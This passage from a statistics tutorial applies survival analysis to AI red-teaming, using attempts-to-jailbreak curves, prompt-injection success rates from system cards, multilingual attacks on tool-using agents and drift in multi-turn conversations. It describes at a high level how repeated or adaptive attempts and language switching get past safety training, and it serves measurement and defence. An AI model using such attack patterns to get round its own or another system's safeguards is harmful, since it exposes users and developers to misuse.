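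Stopping at the first success, though, removes the data needed to tell whether a request's risk changes. The formula behind the individual curves also uses only the number of attempts and the number of successes, so it would give the same curve whether the successes came early, late or evenly throughout. The strongest reason to believe the risk is constant here is the attack's design, since each attempt is a fresh random variation that doesn't depend on earlier replies.

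### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

If frailty explains the curve, a tester can estimate the spread of risks from a small number of attempts per request and use it to predict the results of a larger number. The simplest method, which takes each request's observed success rate p and predicts 1 − (1 − p)^N for N attempts, can underestimate the risk from hard requests. A request that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100. The method would then predict that it never succeeds, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time.

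Feng and colleagues avoid this by fitting the beta distribution to all the requests together. If request i produced k successes in n attempts, its contribution to the log-likelihood is

ln B(k + a, n − k + b) − ln B(a, b),

and the fit chooses the a and b that make the total as large as possible. A request with no successes then counts as one whose risk is probably low but unknown. They forecast survival at a larger budget N from survival at n:

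S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^a.

The test covered 159 harmful requests with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. The largest error was 6.1 points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which makes a model look safer than it is.

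The fit also showed why ranking attacks by their success on the first attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

Small differences in a matter greatly at large budgets. If 20% of requests remain after 100 attempts, the formula predicts that reducing this to 5% will take 1,600 attempts when a = 0.5 and 25,600 when a = 0.25. (The paper's text at one point says that a small a means a rapid rise in risk, but its own formula gives the opposite.)

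The beta distribution is convenient, but it doesn't fit all data. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that requests split into a group that broke on almost every attempt and a long tail that broke rarely. Many never broke in 100 attempts. A single beta distribution could not represent this split, and the forecasting method still fitted badly after the researchers added a share of requests with zero risk.

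*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law itself. It models the differences between prompts with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, so the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. It also attributes the exponential decline seen at very large budgets to the limited number of prompts in a dataset. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and if that prompt breaks once in 5,000 attempts, the pooled hazard can't fall below 0.02%. Once only the hardest prompts remain, the curve becomes exponential.

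These papers attribute the falling hazard to differences between prompts, but they differ on how those differences are distributed. Testers should therefore compare forecasts under at least two assumed distributions before publishing a forecast.

### What could explain Topol's falling hazard

Topol repeated each prompt unchanged. If every attempt also began a new conversation with fresh randomness, earlier refusals could not affect later attempts, so each prompt's risk was constant. The fall in Phi-3 Mini's hazard would then have to come from differences between prompts or from chance, and the earlier likelihood-ratio test makes chance alone an unlikely explanation.

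Topol suggests resetting the context during the high-risk period as a possible defence. This could help only if attempts shared a conversation. If each attempt started a new conversation, the context was already being reset every time.

The results by category show part of the mixture directly. From the published survival figures, the number of prompts that broke in each block of five attempts was:

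| Category | First five attempts | Next five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| General harm | 7 of 20 | 3 of 13 |
| Illegal activities | 4 of 20 | 1 of 16 |

If all 60 prompts had the same constant risk, then at the first block's rate about 14.7 of the remaining 34 should have broken in the second block, but only five did. Giving each category its own constant risk lowers the expected number to 11.5, because few of the easy misinformation prompts were left. Differences between the three categories therefore explain about a third of the gap between 14.7 and five, and the rest would have to come from differences within categories or from chance.

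The beta-geometric model reproduces both overall survival figures exactly with a = 0.245 and b = 0.86. It gives a hazard of 22% on the first attempt and 2.4% on the tenth, and predicts that 28% of prompts would survive 100 attempts. The five curves in the previous section also fit the data exactly, so the fit doesn't prove that the mixture causes the drop in hazard.

### Measuring risk within each prompt

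The remedy is to keep testing after the first failure. The tester gives each prompt the same number of attempts, whatever the replies, and records every result in order. Nguyen and colleagues put each of 50 requests to a model 100 times without changing the wording. Their data could support this analysis if they kept every reply in order.

One test compares the first half of each prompt's attempts with the second half. If a prompt's risk is constant, its harmful replies are equally likely to come in either half, whether the prompt is easy or hard. Suppose 40 prompts get 20 attempts each, and each prompt produces five harmful replies. If risk is constant, about 100 of the 200 harmful replies should come in the first ten attempts, with a standard error of 6.3. A count of 125 would be strong evidence that risk fell within prompts. A count of 104 would be consistent with constant risk, and any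 fall in the pooled hazard would then come mainly from frailty, the mixture of easy and hard prompts.

Prompts that never or always produce a harmful reply add nothing to this comparison, so the test needs prompts of medium difficulty. A set of only the hardest requests will have little statistical power.

A frailty model uses the same data more fully. One version gives prompt i its own level of risk, u(i), and adds a trend g that all prompts share:

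ln(p / (1 − p)) = u(i) + g × t,

where p is the risk at attempt t. If g is zero, risk within prompts is constant. A negative g means that prompts become safer with each attempt, and a positive one means that they become easier to break. The spread of the u(i) values measures frailty. The same model can run on first failures alone, but the estimate of g then depends heavily on the distribution assumed for u(i), which the data can't check.

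If each prompt's risk stays constant, extra attempts per prompt soon add little to estimates of how risk varies across prompts. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 159 prompts, ten attempts each gave much better estimates than five, and 50 did almost as well as 1,000. Adding prompts continues to help, because the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. Detecting a trend over hundreds of attempts still requires running that many.

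The assumption of constant risk can fail unnoticed. Some software returns the same reply to the same prompt if the random seed is fixed, so a prompt either gets past the safety training on the first attempt or never does. A commercial service may change its model during the test or restrict an account after repeated refusals. Testers can limit the effect of changes over time by working in rounds, with one attempt on every prompt per round, and recording the date. An attacker who adapts after each refusal deliberately changes the risk, which calls for a different analysis.

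Fine-tuning raises the same problem. If refusals drop quickly and then level off, the model may have become more resistant, or the weakly protected prompts may have failed first. A tester can keep attempting a prompt after its first failure, but can't continue a training run in the same way because the weights have changed. Repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds does show whether the same prompts fail early each time. If they do, stable differences between prompts explain at least part of the levelling off.

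### Figures from system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Some recent ones give attack success rates after different numbers of attempts, which allows a rough check of whether the hazard is constant. The tests below concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The agent fails if it follows those instructions.

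According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, on a graphical computer interface without extra safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. No constant hazard fits both figures. A constant hazard of 17.8% would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt and practically 100% well before the 200th. The result at 200 attempts implies a constant hazard of only 0.8%, less than a twentieth of the risk measured at the first attempt.

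Two very different mixtures match both figures. One is a beta-geometric model with a = 0.29 and b = 1.35. In the other, 21.4% of cases never fail and the rest face a constant risk of 22.6% per attempt. At ten attempts, which lies between the two measured budgets, the first predicts 50% attack success and the second predicts 73%. A result at ten attempts would help to choose between them, but showing whether risk fell within cases requires the full record of attempts on each one. If the attacker learned from earlier attempts, the risk within cases could have risen while the pooled hazard fell.

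With safeguards on, the attack's success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack never succeeded in 200 attempts, so there are no safety failures from which to estimate the shape of the hazard curve.

Newer models do better, but a success rate at a single number of attempts can't show how the hazard changes over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports success rates after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan: 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 4.6 was given a different test, so these figures don't measure progress since February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

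If the hazard doesn't rise, the success rate at a single attempt budget can still bound the rate at larger budgets. For Opus 5, a constant hazard that produces 2.0% success after 15 attempts is 0.13% per attempt, and it would produce 24% after 200. If instead all the successes came from a few easy cases and the others were immune, the rate would stay at 2.0%. Any mixture of constant hazards that gives 2.0% after 15 attempts must give a rate between 2.0% and 24% after 200.

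## Estimating the effect of drift, language and attacker effort

Even unmeasured differences between prompts can make a hazard appear to fall. Testers do record many other differences, such as the language of a request or how far a user has changed the subject, and can use regression models to estimate how much each one raises or lowers the risk of failure.

### The Cox model

The Cox model gives every unit the same underlying hazard, h₀(t), and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the unit's measured characteristics, called covariates:

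h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

If x is 1 for a request in Urdu and 0 for one in English, exp(β) is the hazard ratio for Urdu. A ratio of 2 means that an unbroken Urdu request has twice the risk of an unbroken English one at every attempt.

The underlying hazard can have any shape, because the method considers only which unit failed at each failure. Suppose eight English and four Urdu requests remain and one of them breaks. With a hazard ratio of 2, the probability that it is an Urdu request is

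(4 × 2) / (8 + 4 × 2) = 50%.

With a hazard ratio of 1, the probability would be 33%. The method multiplies these probabilities over all failures and chooses the β that makes the product largest. The underlying hazard cancels out of each probability, so testers can compare languages without knowing whether that hazard is constant, but they also can't tell from the hazard ratio whether it is.

A hazard ratio also differs from a ratio of cumulative failure rates. In continuous time, the two survival curves satisfy S₁(t) = S₀(t)^HR, where S₀ is survival for English requests, S₁ is survival for the comparison group, and HR is the hazard ratio. If 80% of English requests survive, a hazard ratio of 2 means that 0.8², or 64%, survive in the comparison group, so 36% fail compared with 20% in English. If only 20% of English requests survive, 96% fail in the comparison group compared with 80% in English.

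A stratified Cox model gives each request its own baseline hazard and compares only runs of the same request. This controls for differences in difficulty between requests, but it also means that requests that break at the same attempt in every language provide almost no information about the effect of language.

Covariates can also change during a test. At each failure, the model compares the current values for all units still at risk. These values must be measured before the outcome, because a covariate that depends on how long a unit lasted will seem to predict survival even if it has no effect.

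The model assumes proportional hazards, which means that the hazard ratio stays constant over time. The usual check uses Schoenfeld residuals. For each failure, the residual is the failed unit's covariate value minus its expected value under the model. In the example with a ratio of 2, the expected value is 0.5, so the residual is +0.5 if an Urdu request breaks and −0.5 if an English one does. Mostly positive residuals early and mostly negative ones later would mean that the effect of Urdu weakens with time. A single hazard ratio would then be an average that depends on the length of the test.

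### Models that stretch the clock

Accelerated failure time (AFT) models assume that a covariate stretches or shrinks survival times instead of multiplying the hazard:

ln T = μ + θx + σε,

where ε is random variation and σ sets its size. The factor exp(θ) is the acceleration factor. A factor of 0.5 halves the median survival time and every other percentile, so a share of units that would have survived 20 turns now survives only ten. Despite the name, a factor below 1 means earlier failure.

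Unlike the Cox model, an AFT model usually requires testers to choose a shape for the hazard. If they choose the Weibull, the model is both a proportional-hazards model and an AFT model, and the hazard ratio equals the acceleration factor raised to the power −k, where k is the Weibull shape parameter. Halving survival times then doubles the hazard if k = 1, quadruples it if k = 2 and raises it by 41% if k = 0.5.

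### Drift in conversations with nine models

Li and colleagues used both kinds of regression to study how long models keep to a correct answer. They put 700 questions from 39 academic subjects to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and kept only conversations that began with a correct answer. They then challenged the answer in up to eight follow-up messages, for example by asking whether the model was sure or by claiming that most people disagreed. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure and treated conversations that stayed correct for all eight turns as right-censored. The data contain 36,951 turns.

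The researchers measured drift by converting each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating the distance between embeddings. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the distance between one user message and the next. Cumulative drift is the running total of those distances. A third measure compares each new message with the whole conversation so far. The regressions also included message length, subject, difficulty and which model was used.

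A fifth of the conversations were held back to test the predictions. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs in which the conversation with the higher predicted risk failed first, so random guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. A further comparison used a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees and doesn't assume a particular shape for the hazard.

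| Method | Concordance | Brier score, turn 4 | Brier score, turn 8 | Brier score, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.366 | 0.446 | 0.344 |
| Cox, drift effects vary by model | 0.868 | 0.366 | 0.445 | 0.343 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.267 | 0.027 | 0.180 |
| Weibull AFT, drift effects vary by model | 0.869 | 0.260 | 0.027 | 0.175 |
| Log-normal AFT | 0.872 | 0.265 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
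| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.190 |

All the methods ranked conversations about equally well. Li and colleagues attribute the AFT models' much better Brier scores to how those models handle accelerating risk, but the scores at turn 8 are hard to believe. The log-normal model scored 0.000, which means it predicted almost perfectly which conversations would survive, yet it often ranked pairs of conversations wrongly.

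One possible explanation is that the scoring counted conversations that reached turn 8 as failures. A model that predicted failure for every conversation would then score perfectly, and the Cox model would score worse for correctly predicting that some conversations would survive. Another is that the drift summaries in the AFT models revealed how long each conversation had lasted. Until both are ruled out, the Brier scores are poor evidence that AFT models suit these data better.

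The Schoenfeld check found that the effect of prompt-to-prompt drift changed over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model), but found no clear change in the effect of cumulative drift (p = 0.156). The check cannot support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the risk of failure is not constant, because it tests whether the effect of drift stays the same, and the underlying hazard in a Cox model can take any shape. Estimates of the Weibull shape parameter k, or of the failure rate at each turn, would test that conclusion directly.

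They also turned an AFT model into an alarm. At each turn it calculates the chance of failure within the next two turns, given survival so far:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t).

In 140 test conversations, the alarm went off before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also went off in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. A simple threshold on drift did worse, catching 62% of failures and giving false alarms in 32% of the other conversations. The alarm would be less useful where failures are rare. If only 5% of conversations failed and the same rates held, about one in six conversations that set off the alarm would fail.

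### Is accumulated drift protective?

Abrupt changes between messages were associated with a much higher hazard. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7 and the acceleration factor about 0.15. If drift was kept on its original scale, the hazard ratio is for a one-unit increase in drift, and an increase of 0.3 would multiply the hazard by about 1.6.

Part of this effect may come from the kind of pressure each message applies. The follow-ups use eight fixed templates, so drift largely depends on which template follows which. Moving from a simple request to check the answer to a message that proposes a specific wrong answer changes both the wording and the kind of pressure. The regressions had no covariate for message type, so they can't separate the effects of these two changes.

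Cumulative drift appeared to have the opposite effect, lengthening survival with acceleration factors of 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a changing conversation, and they treat the agreement between the Cox and AFT results as evidence that the effect is real. But survivor selection can produce the same result in both analyses.

Suppose half of all conversations are fragile and half are sturdy. A large change of subject makes 60% of fragile conversations and 6% of sturdy ones fail, while a small change makes 20% of fragile conversations and 2% of sturdy ones fail. One group of 200 conversations starts with a large change and another group of 200 starts with a small one. Both groups then get a small change.

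| First change | Fragile left | Sturdy left | Hazard at the second change | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 7.4% | 62% |
| Small | 80 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 10.1% | 80% |

At the second change, the conversations with more accumulated drift had about a quarter less risk because the earlier, large change had already removed more of the fragile ones. Drift did not make any conversation more robust, and over both turns the group with more drift did much worse.

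The AFT models have a further problem because they use a summary of each conversation's drift. If the summary only covers turns up to the failure, conversations that last longer accumulate more drift, and the regression will make drift look protective. For example, if every message differs from the last by 0.5, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has a cumulative drift of 0.5, while one that lasts eight turns has 3.5.

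The study's risk groups also conflict with its finding that accumulated drift protects a model. Li and colleagues describe the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, and report that its median survival was 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. The protective effect is therefore unproven. A better test would assign message sequences at random and compare whole survival curves from the first turn, as in the last column of the example.

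The failure event measures whether a model keeps its answer, which is only part of honesty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it combines different kinds of failure. Without control conversations and a separate measure of belief, it can't show that models gave answers they believed to be false.

### Attack language in tool-using agents

Talokar and colleagues applied a stratified Cox model to refusals. Their test of ten attack strategies used 176 prompts, made up of four wordings of each of 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, a public test of agents that use software tools. An automated attacker sent up to ten messages per strategy and adapted them to the agent's replies. A strategy succeeded only if a judge found that the agent had completed every step of the plan. Testing on each prompt stopped at the first success.

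The researchers tested three agents in seven languages and stratified the analysis by harmful goal. They measured time in strategies tried, so a hazard ratio compares the chance that the next strategy will succeed, not the risk per message. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the hazard ratio relative to English.

| Attack language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
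| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, some lying above it and some below. Only two differences remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. Telugu lowered the hazard for Qwen3-Next, and Urdu raised it for Gemini 3 Flash. The intervals for GPT-5.1 are wide enough to include sizeable effects, so language may still affect that model.

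The conversation records showed that in Telugu, Qwen3-Next often called the right tools but used them too imperfectly to achieve the attacker's goal. These failures lowered the hazard for Telugu, and a tester who read the hazard ratio alone would mistake them for refusals. A separate score for harmful work completed was slightly higher in Telugu (74.1) than in English (72.6).

After ten strategies, the attack had succeeded on 80% of prompts in Telugu and 85% in English. The interval for Telugu implies a hazard ratio of about 0.57. If that ratio applied to the whole English curve, the Telugu success rate would be only about 66%. The effect of language may have weakened over later strategies, or it may be stronger within each goal than in the pooled data, because easy goals break quickly in any language. A Schoenfeld check would help distinguish these explanations.

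For GPT-5.1, the attack success rate was 44% in English, but 77% of prompts succeeded in at least one of the seven languages. The combined figure allows up to 70 attempts per prompt instead of ten, so it doesn't show that switching languages helps an attacker. Running the English test seven times would give a fair comparison.

Talokar and colleagues call their sum of 1 − S(s) over the ten strategies the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. It equals the average score across prompts, where a prompt scores 10 if it breaks on the first strategy, 1 if it breaks on the tenth, and 0 if it never breaks. If half of all prompts break, the measure is 5 when they all break on the first strategy and 0.5 when they all break on the tenth. In English, Qwen3-Next was the weakest agent on this measure, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest, followed by GPT-5.1.

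### Agents that stop waiting for a reward

With only ten or 20 possible failure times, many units fail at the same step, which makes the Cox calculation awkward. A discrete-time hazard model avoids this by using logistic regression on every step of every run:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + βx.

Each step has its own baseline α(t), and exp(β) is an odds ratio, which is close to the hazard ratio when the hazard is small. For example, an odds ratio of 8.65 raises a hazard of 0.7% about eightfold, to 5.7%, but a hazard of 6.2% only about sixfold, to 36%.

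*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) fitted this model to 84,540 runs of eight older or smaller language models. The task imitates the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or claims one marshmallow and ends the run. The failure event, called a claim, is taking the smaller reward early, which the rules allow at any time.

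The researchers varied the agent's assigned age and desire for marshmallows, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before acting. At each step, agents playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of claiming a marshmallow compared with agents playing an adult, and agents playing a senior had 5.6 times the odds. Having to question itself raised an agent's odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices made no clear difference. The large effects of age show that an assigned role can strongly change a hazard, but they are weak evidence of declining consistency, since an agent told to play a child who craves marshmallows may be following its instructions when it takes one.

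Across all eight models, about 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step, and the average risk over the remaining steps was about 0.7% per step. The shape of the hazard varied by model. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both early and late peaks. A single set of step effects can't represent these differences, so it would be better to stratify the regression by model.

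Bogdanov and colleagues report a median time to claim of about 17 steps, but this cannot be the median for all agents, because 82% never claimed. It also cannot be the median for the agents that did claim, because they took less than five steps on average. The restricted mean for all agents was 16.5 steps, and the agents that waited to the end account for 15.7 of those steps even if each is counted as only 19 steps.

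### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each model, meaning an attack that works across a range of harmful requests on that topic. They needed ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

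Each model contributes only one failure time. If the hazard per expert hour were constant for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average times would run from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. For an observed ratio of 42, the interval would be 1.1 to about 1,600. Ten independent efforts per model with the same observed ratio would narrow it to between 17 and 103.

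The two times also measure different work. The experts broke the earlier model with a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes exclude the time other people spent finding it. For the later model, the experts had to develop a new attack.

The ratio doesn't establish a general trend either. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the UK AI Security Institute said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. The time needed to break models available at the same time can therefore differ tenfold between companies, though the talk gives no larger sample. The institute also found much less progress outside biological misuse, and almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes stronger protection mainly to the effort companies put into it.

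Newer results show the same unevenness. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for harmful cybersecurity requests. The earlier tests covered a different subject and a different model, so the similar time doesn't show that progress has stopped.

The research organisation FAR.AI measured attacker effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Those last two costs are right-censored, so the reported spread of more than a hundredfold is a minimum.

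### Long conversations

The studies above provide little evidence on whether refusals weaken as a conversation grows longer. Li and colleagues measured correct answers and stopped after eight turns, and Bogdanov and colleagues measured patience rather than refusals.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories (longer sequences of messages and actions). This comparison would hold even if both models became easier to jailbreak as a conversation grew, as long as Astra remained more resistant than Sol.

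A direct test would place the same harmful request after one, 20 or 100 harmless turns, with the number assigned at random. Every conversation would reach the request, so survivor selection could not affect the comparison. The tester should also vary the subject of the harmless turns, because it may matter more than their number.

### Models that change while in use

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks when it released GPT-5.6, and it continued automated attacks on the model afterward. It also updated GPT-5.5's protections after the UK institute's test, and the institute could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the version it attacked.

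Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Fable 5. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that the model returned from a temporary shutdown with an updated safety classifier, a separate system that screens for harmful use. Anthropic said that in more than 99% of cases the update blocked the attack that had prompted it. Such a fix can reduce the hazard from one known attack almost to zero without changing the risk from others.

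New versions can change the hazard even more broadly. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who treated the two versions as one continuing model would see the hazard fall sharply and might wrongly conclude that the surviving prompts were harder.

OpenAI also applies more cautious protections to accounts it considers higher-risk. Hundreds of harmful requests from one account could trigger them, so a tester's earlier attempts might lower the hazard for later ones. Testers should record which account they use and, if the company permits it, spread attempts across several accounts.

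If the company announces its updates, testers can either give each version its own baseline hazard or stop observing at the update and treat unbroken prompts as censored. But companies often issue a fix because an attack has started to work, so this censoring may be informative and make the old version's estimated survival too high. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid this problem because the developer can't alter copies that people already have. A tester can attack the same weights again years later, and any change in the time it takes must come from the attackers or their methods.

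## Handling runs that end in some other way

A run can end without a safety failure if a company replaces the model before anyone breaks its safety training, or if fine-tuning makes the model useless before removing its refusals. The tester then has to decide how to classify that ending.

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) defines a competing event as any event that makes the event of interest impossible. If training reduces a model to repeating a single word, that collapse is a competing event for safety failure, because the model can no longer give a useful answer to a harmful request. Censoring, by contrast, only hides a failure that could still happen, as when a machine fault stops a training run.

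| Ending | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| The model loses its capability during fine-tuning | Competing event |
| The tester gives up | Censoring, because the model could still fail if someone continued |
| A real attacker gives up | Competing event |
| The company blocks the account | Competing event in a test of the whole service, censoring in a test of the model alone |
| The conversation ends | Competing event if a real user leaves, censoring if the tester set the number of turns |
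| The company replaces the model | Competing event if the question is whether anyone breaks this version while it is in use, otherwise censoring |

How to handle these runs depends on the question. A company estimating how often attackers will succeed should count blocked accounts as competing events, because blocking is part of its protection. A researcher comparing the models themselves wants to know what would have happened without the block. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models real attackers, so its simulation limits how long each misuse attempt lasts, and some attempts end before they succeed.

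### Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence

When a run can end in several ways, each ending has its own hazard. The cause-specific hazard of ending k is

h_k(t) = Pr(T = t and the ending is k, given T ≥ t),

where T is the time of the first event of any kind. S(t) is now the probability that no event of any kind has happened by time t. The cumulative incidence of ending k is the probability that a run has ended in that way by time t:

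F_k(t) = Σ h_k(u) × S(u − 1),

where the sum runs over all steps u up to t. To end in this way at step u, a run must first get through the earlier steps without any event.

Suppose that at every step of harmful fine-tuning, a model that is still safe and capable has a 0.002 chance of losing its safety and a 0.003 chance of collapsing. The total hazard is 0.005, so 0.995^300, or 22%, of runs are intact after 300 steps. Safety loss makes up 0.002/0.005, or 40%, of all endings, which gives

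F(300) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.995^300) = 31%.

The other 47% of runs collapsed first.

A tester who treats collapse as censoring and uses the Kaplan–Meier method would estimate that 1 − 0.998^300, or 45%, of runs lose safety by step 300. That is the share that would lose safety if collapse were impossible. *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis* explains that this figure does not estimate the cumulative incidence. Treating safety loss as censoring in the same way would put collapse at 59%. The two estimates add up to 104%, so they can't both be shares of the same runs.

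The 45% figure also assumes that the censoring is non-informative, which can't be checked from the data. If the models prone to collapse are also prone to losing safety, the true answer to the hypothetical question is higher than 45%.

Mistaking collapse for safety causes a different error. Only 40% of these runs will ever lose safety before they collapse. If a tester keeps scoring collapsed models as safe because their replies are harmless nonsense, the curve will level off at 40%, and the other 60% of runs will look immune.

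### An Aalen–Johansen estimate by hand

The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates cumulative incidence from data that include censored runs. At each event, it multiplies the share of runs still intact by d/n, where d is the number of runs that ended in a given way and n is the number at risk.

In the earlier example of ten fine-tuning runs, machine faults ended one run at step 90 and another at step 150. Suppose the run that stopped at step 150 had instead ended in a capability collapse.

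| Step | Runs at risk | Event | Share intact before | Added to safety loss | Added to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 safety loss | 1.000 | 0.100 | – |
| 70 | 9 | 2 safety losses | 0.900 | 0.200 | – |
| 120 | 6 | 1 safety loss | 0.700 | 0.117 | – |
| 150 | 5 | 1 collapse | 0.583 | – | 0.117 |
| 200 | 4 | 1 safety loss | 0.467 | 0.117 | – |

By step 200, an estimated 53% of runs have lost safety, 12% have collapsed and 35% are intact. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of safety loss, with collapse censored, was 56%. The difference is small because only one run collapsed.

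### What the Fine–Gray model adds

Regression can estimate how a condition, such as a defence, affects each cause-specific hazard. The usual method is a Cox model that removes a run from the risk set when a competing event occurs. *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* recommends this method for questions about causes, such as whether an exposure contributes to a disease.

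A higher cause-specific hazard does not always mean a higher cumulative incidence. Suppose a defence raises the hazard of collapse in the worked example from 0.003 to 0.006 and the hazard of safety loss from 0.002 to 0.0025. The hazard ratio for safety loss is 1.25, but the share of runs that lose safety first by step 300 drops from 31% to 27% because more runs collapse before losing safety. According to *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, this complication led Fine and Gray to develop their model.

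The Fine–Gray model keeps collapsed runs in the risk set, as if their time to safety loss were infinite. It works with the subdistribution hazard,

h*(t) = (F(t) − F(t − 1)) / (1 − F(t − 1)),

where F is the cumulative incidence of safety loss. A condition multiplies this hazard by a constant factor. A factor above 1 means a higher cumulative incidence and a factor below 1 means a lower one.

In practice, that factor can change over time. In the example, the ratio of the two subdistribution hazards starts at 1.25 and falls to about 0.41 by step 300, although the ratio of the cause-specific hazards stays constant. *Rare Event Approximation Between Subdistribution Hazard Ratio and Cause-specific Hazard Ratio* gives similar examples where one ratio stays at 0.2 while the other rises or falls. It is therefore best to plot the cumulative incidence curves alongside any Fine–Gray result.

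The subdistribution hazard is also unsuitable for judging whether risk is constant. In the undefended runs, it falls from 0.0020 to about 0.0006 by step 300 only because collapsed runs accumulate in the denominator, while the cause-specific hazard stays at 0.002 throughout.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard | How risky is the next step for a model that is still safe and capable? | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
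| Cumulative incidence at step 300 | How many runs lose safety before they collapse? | 31% | 27% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate with collapse censored | How many would lose safety if collapse were impossible? | 45% | 53% |
| Fine–Gray ratio | Does the defence raise or lower the cumulative incidence? | 1 (reference) | From 1.25 down to 0.41 |

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* distinguishes a total effect from a direct effect that doesn't operate through the competing event. Here the defence's total effect lowers safety loss by 4 percentage points, but its direct effect raises it by 8. Someone worried about models that are both harmful and useful would care about the total effect, while someone trying to make refusals themselves more durable would care about the direct effect.

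### Refusal loss, honesty loss and over-refusal

The same method can separate different safety failures. A tester might record whether the model in each run first stops refusing harmful requests, becomes dishonest, or starts refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). Each event needs its own test and threshold. If the model crosses two thresholds between one checkpoint and the next, their order is unknown, and the tester should record a joint failure.

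Suppose the hazards per step are 0.002 for refusal loss, 0.001 for honesty loss and 0.0005 for over-refusal. By step 300, honesty loss is the first failure in 19% of runs. If a new training method eliminated refusal loss and changed nothing else, that figure would rise to 24%, because more runs would last long enough to lose honesty. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk* describes the same indirect effect in medicine. A tester who saw only the increase might wrongly conclude that the new method harms honesty.

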